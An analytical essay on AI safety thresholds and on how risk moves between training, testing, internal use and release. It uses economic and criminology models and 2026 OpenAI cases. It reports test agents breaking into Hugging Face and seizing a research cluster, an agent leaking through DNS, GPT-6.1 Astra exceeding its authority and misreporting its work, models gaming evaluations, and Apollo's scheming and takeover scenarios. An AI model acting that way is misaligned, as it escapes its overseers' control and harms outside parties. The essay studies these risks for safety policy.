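# Safety thresholds for AI release and the movement of risk between stages of development

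## The stages of AI development and the safety checks between them

An AI safety threshold is a level of capability, risk or protection that determines whether a model may be used more widely. AI companies began publishing these thresholds in voluntary policies in September 2023, and California now requires large developers to write theirs down and comply with them. The best-known check comes just before release, when a model becomes available to people outside the company. But a model can do harm well before release and long after it, and companies differ considerably in what they check at other times.

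A model goes through several stages, each with its own risks: training, testing, internal deployment (practical use inside the company that built it), release, and later use and modification. Between two stages there may be a gate, a point at which someone can decide to stop the model from advancing. That decision depends heavily on safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, isolating it from the internet or monitoring its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three broader stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next.

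### From pretraining to modification

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, makes a convenient example, because the company wrote about several of its stages as they happened.

AI development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. At this stage the model mostly produces text and can hurt few people unless someone steals it. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets its abilities without the developer's monitoring and filters. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven included measures to secure the weights.

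Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever earned high scores. Many of these tasks involve running code or searching for information, so the model's actions can affect outsiders if they escape the training environment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI wants tight control at this stage because the models have not finished their safety training, they take too many actions for a person to look at each one, and researchers sometimes run them in larger groups than any customer would (10,000 agents at once, in work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations).

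The same report describes a leak on 20 September 2026, when an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) exploited a misconfigured DNS service (the system that matches internet names to addresses) and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours.

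Testing overlaps with training and has its own hazards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, together with the best available supporting software, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. This is sensible, but it gives testers one of the least guarded forms of the model, and other people's safety depends on how well it is isolated. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser during testing and chained them together until it could run commands on the underlying computer.

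A test that misses a danger can also lead to harm later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

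In internal deployment, employees take the model out of isolation and use it for work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Leaked secrets or damaged systems could harm the company first, but its customers are exposed too, since the model now has access to the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards the move as a large change in risk and requires tests beforehand of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. For Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which the model must pass before internal use.

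OpenAI then released Astra in steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. In a limited release, the developer knows its customers and can watch them closely. General release brings many more users, tasks and settings. Some of those users want to do harm, so the likely victims are third parties, such as the targets of a cyberattack or of a weapon the model helped somebody build. At this stage, OpenAI also investigates after the fact, looking across accounts for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

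A model can also change after release. Customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), developers attach new tools, and a company that publishes the weights cannot recall them. Any of these changes can make the model more capable than the version the testers saw, or weaken its safeguards. OpenAI therefore treats a significant change in the conditions of use as a new deployment that needs another review. However, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model it has already judged below its thresholds.

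### What happens when a model fails

A safety check has no effect unless failing it changes what the developer does. The developer can respond by adding safeguards, retraining the model, narrowing access, or delaying the release or cancelling it. OpenAI did most of these in 2026.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new system checks every token (the small unit of text in which a model works) for signs of trouble, which uses roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. In August it also announced a pause of about two weeks in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and after the September leak it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It is holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for now. Anthropic,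 the maker of the Claude models, delayed an earlier stage of development, putting off the pretraining of new models by six weeks, although it denies that any safety incident prompted the decision.

Developers can release a model while restricting access to some of its capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a model that would help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but would not write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Vetted users in the Daybreak programme were to get more access later. Retraining changes the model itself, and OpenAI says new training methods made Astra's refusals much harder to get around than its predecessor's. Abandonment is the rarest outcome, at least in written policies. In its policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta promises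 to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level of risk if no mitigation works.

These responses reduce risk at different stages. Retraining, if it works, makes the model safer at every later stage. A filter on the public product has no effect when an employee uses the model without it. Delaying a model leaves its weights on the company's servers, where staff can keep working with it unless an earlier gate has also closed.

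### Compute, capability and safeguards

The word "threshold" covers measurements of different things, and it matters which one a rule uses.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can calculate the number before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it. But training compute is a rough guide to danger and is probably becoming less reliable, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI sets no compute threshold of its own in its Preparedness Framework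 and covers the legal definitions separately in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. This is much closer to what people worry about, but much harder to measure, because the developer has to get the model to show the ability, and a poor result may only mean that the test was bad.

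OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a measure that lies between the two. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws partly on TechCrunch's reporting, says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit. The limits would be based on perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text) alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

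A safeguard threshold applies to the protection around the model. For each route to severe harm, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and the level it must reach. Under this scheme, a model that reaches a capability threshold needs safeguards, and it may proceed only if they meet the safeguard threshold. The overall standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no number attached. A critique on a discussion forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the policy leaves the required level of assurance open and so "isn't much of a commitment". That objection seems fair, because two honest reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had passed.

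### "High" and "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in at a single company would normally cause far less harm than that, and OpenAI covers lesser harms with other policies.

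A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model has Critical capability if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, this means it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

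OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment. For a Critical model it requires them during development as well, whether or not it ever plans a release. The specific guidelines at the High level are less even than that summary suggests:

| Area | During development | For large-scale internal deployment | Before external deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | None listed | Safeguards against misuse |
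| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | None listed | None listed |

Only the cybersecurity guidelines include a safeguard for the stage when employees use the model at scale. The framework applies to agents that never leave the company only if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. At the Critical level, the guideline in all three areas is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

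In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite, saying the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model, in cybersecurity, under the existing framework. The post itself explained which safeguards such a model requires. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A framework to codify the practice was still being prepared.

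OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety* page lists no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the 18 November post on managing risk explains current practice without replacing the policy. As far as the public record shows at the start of December 2026, version 2, from April 2025, is still current. OpenAI's practice now goes well beyond it, especially during training, when the company now keeps frontier models off the live internet.

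### Who certifies

Certification is the finding that a model has met a threshold. OpenAI certifies its own models. Staff compile one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, which management accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the process. Outside evaluators assess capabilities if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, and then "when available and feasible". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and that OpenAI disputes this.

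Other developers work in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the field as voluntary, and even California's law leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the assessors may receive materials including training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives Apollo's terms. Apollo will provide six people for four months and publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't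 be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Under the framework, management still decides whether a model passes the safety check.

Developers thus decide for themselves which safety checks to have, and some have one only at release. In METR's comparison of twelve companies, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. If a model failed its check at one of these three companies, it would stay off the market, but the published conditions would not require the company to stop developing it. This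 raises the question of what happens at the other stages if a developer or a legislature tightens only the release check.

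## How to measure whether risk has moved

A stricter release check can make the released model safer while the same model does more damage inside the company. Finding out whether the check helped overall requires adding up the harm at every stage, before and after the change, and then working out how much of the difference the check caused.

### Adding up the harm

Total expected harm is

H = Σ hᵢtᵢ

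where hᵢ is the expected harm per month at stage i, tᵢ is the number of months spent there, and the sum runs over all the stages. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% monthly chance of an accident that does 100 units of damage comes to 1 unit a month. The unit could be a death or a million dollars, so long as it is the same at every stage. Stages can overlap: a company usually goes on using a model internally after releasing it, and both stages then add to the total in the same months.

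A stricter gate can increase harm elsewhere by raising t or h. It raises t for internal deployment if it keeps a model inside the company for three more months. It might raise h, the danger per month, if engineers take less care in testing because they trust the release check to catch everything. Similarly, longer restrictions at an early stage of driver licensing may leave drivers with less practice for the next stage. The sum can also include other companies' products, since a rule for one company may let another do less to reduce risk.

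The displacement ratio, D, compares the harm added in these ways with the harm the gate prevented:

D = harm added elsewhere ÷ harm prevented at the tightened gate

Total harm falls by the amount prevented at the gate multiplied by (1 − D). If D is below 0, the other stages also became safer. If it is 0, harm at those stages did not change. If it is between 0 and 1, harm rose at other stages, but by less than the gate prevented, so the rule still helped. If it is 1, the harm moved and the total stayed the same, and if it is above 1, the rule increased total harm. If the gate prevented no harm, D is undefined and any harm added elsewhere increases the total.

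D measures a change, so it is a poor guide to which stage is most dangerous. Suppose internal deployment lasts equally long and does 50 units of harm a month both before and after a company tightens its release gate. D is then 0, even though internal deployment may still be the most dangerous stage.

Because H is an average, it doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from a tiny chance of catastrophe. Two policies can have the same H even though one of them could kill thousands of people. H also doesn't account for who bears the harm. Moving a unit of harm from strangers to the company's own servers leaves H unchanged, though most people would consider it an improvement.

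### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real company.

A developer uses a model internally for 2 months and then releases it, after which it does 10 units of harm. The developer then adopts a stricter release gate. The next model, otherwise identical, spends 5 months inside the company while staff get it ready to pass, and does 6 units of harm after release, so the gate has prevented 4 units.

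If internal use does 1 unit of harm a month, the harm inside the company rises from 2 units to 5. D is 3/4, which means that this rise cancels three quarters of the rule's benefit. The rule is still worth having because total harm falls from 12 units to 11.

If internal use causes 1.5 units of harm a month, harm inside the company rises from 3 units to 7.5. D is then 4.5/4, or 1.125, and total harm rises from 13 units to 13.5. Total harm rises whenever internal use causes more than 1⅓ units a month, because at that rate the three extra months add 4 units, the same amount that is saved.

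Now suppose the developer adds an internal safeguard along with the stricter gate, such as closer monitoring of what the model does for staff, and this halves the monthly harm inside the company from 1.5 to 0.75. Total harm there rises only from 3 to 3.75, even though the model stays there for 5 months, and D drops to about 0.19.

| Harm per month inside | Harm inside, before and after | Harm after release, before and after | Total, before and after | D |
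| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 → 5 | 10 → 6 | 12 → 11 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 3 → 7.5 | 10 → 6 | 13 → 13.5 | 1.125 |
| 1.5, halved by a safeguard | 3 → 3.75 | 10 → 6 | 13 → 9.75 | 0.19 |

The result in the last row depends on why the developer added the safeguard. If the developer would have added it even without the stricter gate, the fair comparison is with 2 months at the lower rate, which is 1.5 units. In that case the stricter gate added 2.25 units inside the company, and D is about 0.56, three times as high. The two calculations differ only in what they assume would have happened without the stricter gate, which nobody can observe directly.

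### Why people shift risk or effort

In the example, the harm inside the company grows because the internal stage lasts longer, not because anyone behaves worse. But people also respond to safety rules, sometimes in ways that undo part of the benefit.

The best-known version of this argument is about cars. In 1966 the United States introduced its first car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other devices. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that drivers who are less likely to be hurt in a crash have less reason to drive carefully. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls finding that the regulations led to more accidents, but that the accidents tended to be less harmful and the number of drivers killed stayed about the same.

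Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the reasoning for airbags. Drivers want to be safe but they also want to arrive sooner, and they trade one against the other. An airbag makes speed cheaper, because driving at any given speed now carries less risk of injury. The net effect on injuries therefore has two parts:

net effect = direct effect of the airbag + (extra speed it encourages × effect of speed on injuries)

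The direct effect is negative, and engineers had estimated it at about 20% fewer injuries. The part in brackets is positive if drivers speed up. A driver could keep the whole benefit as safety, use it all to drive faster, split it between the two, or even end up less safe than before. Economic theory allows all of these outcomes, so the size of the offset has to be estimated from data.

Studies of car safety rules have mostly not found that riskier driving fully offsets their benefits. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant support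 for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis with 22 more years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars.

The same research also covers deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the cars, which should rise if belted drivers become reckless. In most estimates, these deaths barely changed. The fall in occupants' deaths already includes any change in how people drive, so the deaths outside the car are the harm added elsewhere, and D is near 0. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside the car in states that moved from a weaker belt law to a stronger one.

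Winston and colleagues come closest to supporting Peltzman. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag, and found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips. However, their original sample contained only 32 accidents with even a possible injury, compared with 614 that damaged only property, so the study could easily have missed a real reduction in injuries.

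Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the response. That seems right. The theory gives a reason to look for displacement after a safety rule is introduced, but doesn't justify assuming that displacement cancels the rule's benefit.

Peltzman's drivers choose to take more risk. People can also make a stage more dangerous by neglecting it, because their time is limited and someone is checking their work at another stage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Opponents of such schemes say the teacher will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

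In the model, the worker puts effort e₁ into the measured task and e₂ into the unmeasured one, and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. C is the personal cost of the effort. Suppose that the worker does some of each task. It follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations that a small increase in the bonus changes e₂ in proportion to

−C₁₂ ÷ (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much extra work on one task makes further work on the other more tiring. The denominator is always positive in the model, so the sign of the fraction depends on the sign of C₁₂. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and a larger bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus also increases effort on the unmeasured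 task.

In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour on one task as tiring as an hour on the other. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to spend no time on the unmeasured one, since those hours earn nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house, where the owner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. The fixed sum works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks.

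An AI company's release evaluation resembles the teacher's test. If the same engineers prepare the release evaluation and secure the model against misuse by staff, a stricter evaluation may leave them less time for internal security. But if they retrain the model to pass and the retraining makes it better behaved everywhere, internal use also gets safer without extra work, and D could be negative. The analogy is loose because developers do not earn a bonus for each point on a safety evaluation, and a company, unlike the teacher, can add hours by hiring more people.

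Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can protect an unmeasured task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for tasks that compete with it. Where performance is hard to measure, outright restrictions can replace incentives. In the slides for his Nobel Prize lecture (2018), Holmstrom cites BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a case of output incentives that were too strong "at the expense of safety". The example is an illustration rather than an investigation of the accident.

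### Looking for displacement in crime

Criminologists have tested for displacement more often than almost anyone else, because critics of crime prevention keep saying that a burglar who meets a locked door will simply try the next street. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, developed a measure for this called the weighted displacement quotient. It compares crime in three areas:

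WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of crimes in the target area, where the police or the city made a change. B is the number in a nearby area to which crime might move, and C is the number in a similar area that the change should not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark counts from before and after the change. Dividing by C removes any general trend, so that a citywide crime wave does not look like displacement.

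Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 50 to 60 next door, while the comparison area stays at 100. The top of the fraction is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the bottom is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The quotient is −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented burglaries appear to have moved next door. But if burglaries in the comparison area had risen from 100 to 120, the top would be 60/120 − 50/100 = 0, and the ten extra burglaries next door would match the general trend.

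The weighted displacement quotient is the displacement ratio D with the sign reversed and crimes in place of harm. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) explains that a negative quotient indicates displacement. A value below −1 means that the nearby area lost more than the target area gained. A positive quotient means that crime fell in both areas, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. The quotient counts a murder and a stolen bicycle equally unless the researcher separates them.

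Cahill used the quotient on public housing that American cities were demolishing and rebuilding. She drew two rings around each site, one reaching 1,000 feet out and the next 2,000 feet, and looked for crime that had moved into them. In Washington, D.C., the benefits spread outwards fairly consistently. In Milwaukee the results were mixed, and some of the quotients showed displacement. She regards the quotient as descriptive only, because it can show that crime rose nearby as it fell in the target area, but not that one caused the other.

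Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit in particular settings, for instance with better locks. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened elsewhere, of which 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the sizes, displacement tended to be smaller than the original gain, so D was usually below 1. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed police operations in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* and concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that diffusion seems more likely.

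The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises using the near-equal percentages only as a general guide, because many of the studies had weak designs and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data. The reviewers also recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is a weak test.

The evaluators also looked mainly for displacement that was easy to check. Guerette and Bowers found displacement to other places in 23% of the observations where evaluators checked for it. Few evaluators checked for displacement to other times of day or other kinds of target, but those who did found it 36% of the time for times of day and 33% for targets. These rates may be higher because evaluators checked only where they already suspected displacement. Even so, a study that searches one neighbouring area can easily miss harm that went somewhere else.

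It would be a mistake to apply the 26% figure to AI. Some frustrated burglars give up for the day, but a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to use it somewhere. AI companies also have far fewer places to move risk than burglars have places to move crime. The crime research is still a useful correction to the intuition that a problem will just move elsewhere, which was wrong about as often as the opposite.

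### What a causal claim needs

To show that a stricter release threshold moved risk, a researcher needs the date the threshold changed, a comparison group that did not change its threshold, and measurements of harm at the other stages of development.

The seat-belt research has all of these. American states passed their laws in different years, so Anderson and colleagues could compare the trend in death rates in each state that passed a law with the trend in states that had not. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for events that affected the whole country in a given year. They found that death rates had moved in parallel before the laws took effect. In one version of the analysis, occupants' deaths fell by about 5% in the year of a strong law and by more than 8% after four years or longer. The researchers also had a count of deaths outside the car, which they needed to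 measure displacement.

Leaving out any of these can give the wrong answer. Without a comparison group, the researcher has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Peltzman had to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulations, and his result depended on that estimate.

A comparison group can also mislead if its members differ in ways that affect the outcome. Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags, so a simple comparison would have attributed the effects of their caution to the airbags. Similarly, the AI companies with the strictest release thresholds may also guard their internal models best, which would make strict thresholds look as if they improved safety both before and after release. Or a company may tighten its threshold because its newest model is unusually dangerous. Accidents inside the company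 would then rise as the threshold tightened, which would look like displacement even if the threshold had not caused them.

Harm inside an AI company is also hard to count. Outsiders learn of most internal incidents only if the company tells them, and better monitoring turns up more incidents. OpenAI's new system for checking every token during training may well find more problems than its predecessor did, even if training has become safer. A researcher would need a measure that does not depend on how closely the company monitors its systems, such as damage reported by outside victims, but few such cases exist.

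The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test is strong evidence that testing can be dangerous, and that h in the formula is higher for testing than many people had assumed. Showing that risk was displaced would also require evidence that a stricter release threshold led OpenAI to test the models for longer, or in weaker isolation, than it otherwise would have.

With so few large developers, a study as good as the seat-belt research may never be possible for AI. Partial evidence is easier to get. If company records showed that a stricter gate kept a model in internal deployment for three extra months, a researcher could multiply those months by a separate estimate of the monthly harm to get a rough figure for the added risk. This assumes that the monthly harm stayed the same during the delay. If the company used the extra time to improve its internal safeguards, the figure would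 be too high.

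## Risk inside the company while release is withheld

When a model fails a release check, its weights stay on the developer's servers, where employees can use the model for their own work, researchers can train it further and thieves can steal it. A release gate prevents none of this, and holding the model back for repairs may lengthen the period in which it can happen.

A model can meet a developer's safety threshold for internal use but not its threshold for release, in which case staff can use it but customers can't. If the developer raises the release threshold and leaves the internal one unchanged, more models will fall between the two.

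It makes sense for safety thresholds to be somewhat stricter for release than for internal use, because the public includes people who want help with a weapon, whereas a company can choose its employees. But a model that ignores instructions may ignore an employee's as readily as a customer's, and inside the company it may be able to reach source code and infrastructure that customers can't access.

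### METR's objection to relying on release tests

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model before its public release. Carmakers crash-test cars, toymakers check for choking hazards and drug companies run clinical trials. Testing before sale is early enough in those industries because the main danger is to the consumer. METR thinks powerful AI is more like research on dangerous pathogens, where governments require strong security long before there is a product to sell.

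METR describes three ways a private model could hurt the public. Someone could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. Or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company or persuading people to help it. A release test does little to prevent theft, and nothing to prevent misuse by staff who started using the model before the test. It also can't catch a model that misbehaves during training.

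The risk of theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end the risks from public and internal use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody is running the model. Pausing work on a dangerous model therefore leaves the risk of theft in place unless the company also secures the weights or deletes them.

METR still considers release tests necessary, since they can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or weapons. It asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to tell the public how they make these decisions. It concedes that openness can conflict with security, because thieves are less likely to try to steal a model they have never heard of.

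METR objects that developers neglect the earlier stages, whatever the reason. It recommends more emphasis on those stages "instead of more pre-deployment testing", which suggests that the two compete somewhat for developers' attention, but none of this amounts to a claim that stricter release tests make the earlier stages worse.

### Apollo's two scenarios

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, gives several reasons to expect internal deployment to be more dangerous than external deployment. The internal version may lack safeguards that the public version has. Employees may have unusual control over it, including the ability to write its standing instructions. The company may also give it far more important work than most customers would, especially research on the next generation of AI.

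In the first scenario, people lose control of the AI. A company lets a model do part of its AI research. In the report's example, the model triples the rate at which the company's algorithms improve, so the company hands over more of the work. Suppose the model is also "scheming", which means it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to behave well. Its research job gives it access to computing power and lets it help design its successors. Each successor speeds up the work again, and people understand less and less of it. Outsiders might have almost no warning, because they normally follow progress in AI through the models that companies release.

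The second scenario could happen even if the model follows instructions. A few people control a model far more capable than anything available outside the company, and they use it to gain economic and political power that nobody else can see or check. Stix and colleagues think this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

Both scenarios involve systems well beyond those of early 2025. The report acknowledges that very little is publicly known about how companies guard their internal models. The scenarios describe how things could go wrong but don't estimate how often they will.

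Withholding a model would make both scenarios more likely if it extended the time that only insiders had it. But that time could grow even if nobody tightened a safety threshold. Stix and colleagues argue that a company that can use its best model to improve its own research may prefer to keep the model from competitors, possibly for as long as it is in service.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its task and its authorisation, and did not properly report its work to users. It was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it kept going when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence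 and staying within scope.

The public knows less about the tests themselves. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had recently claimed progress in one of the same areas, rating that model better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

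Jain also told the Journal that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and with users, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Boston 25 News, 2026). This suggests that the bar for internal use is lower, although Jain did not say by how much. A lower bar would be easy to defend if GPT-6.1 Astra had been too willing to help criminals, since few employees would ask for such help. It is harder to defend for the faults Jain described, because an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did is a problem for whoever supervises it. Inside OpenAI, it could do this while working on the company's own systems.

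OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing the model internally, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The Associated Press (2026) called the decision a delay, while Free Press Journal wrote that OpenAI had abandoned the release. Repairing a model for a later release means more training and testing, but a company may soon stop using a model it has given up on. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, so activity inside the company may have fallen at about the time it withheld the model.

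GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a good example of how risk could move inside a company. Whether it did depends on what OpenAI's staff did with the model afterwards.

### The Hugging Face breach

Much more is public about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to Internal Model 1, a research model the company never intended to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part.

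The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

OpenAI had many of the right safeguards but did not use them in this test. It ran the models without the classifiers, standing instructions and surrounding software that restrain the versions customers use. OpenAI later found that its production software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and was using them on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on this test.

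OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company used lessons from the incident to improve how well the monitors detect this kind of behaviour.

People also missed chances to stop it. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, but the staff who dealt with the outage did not realise what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

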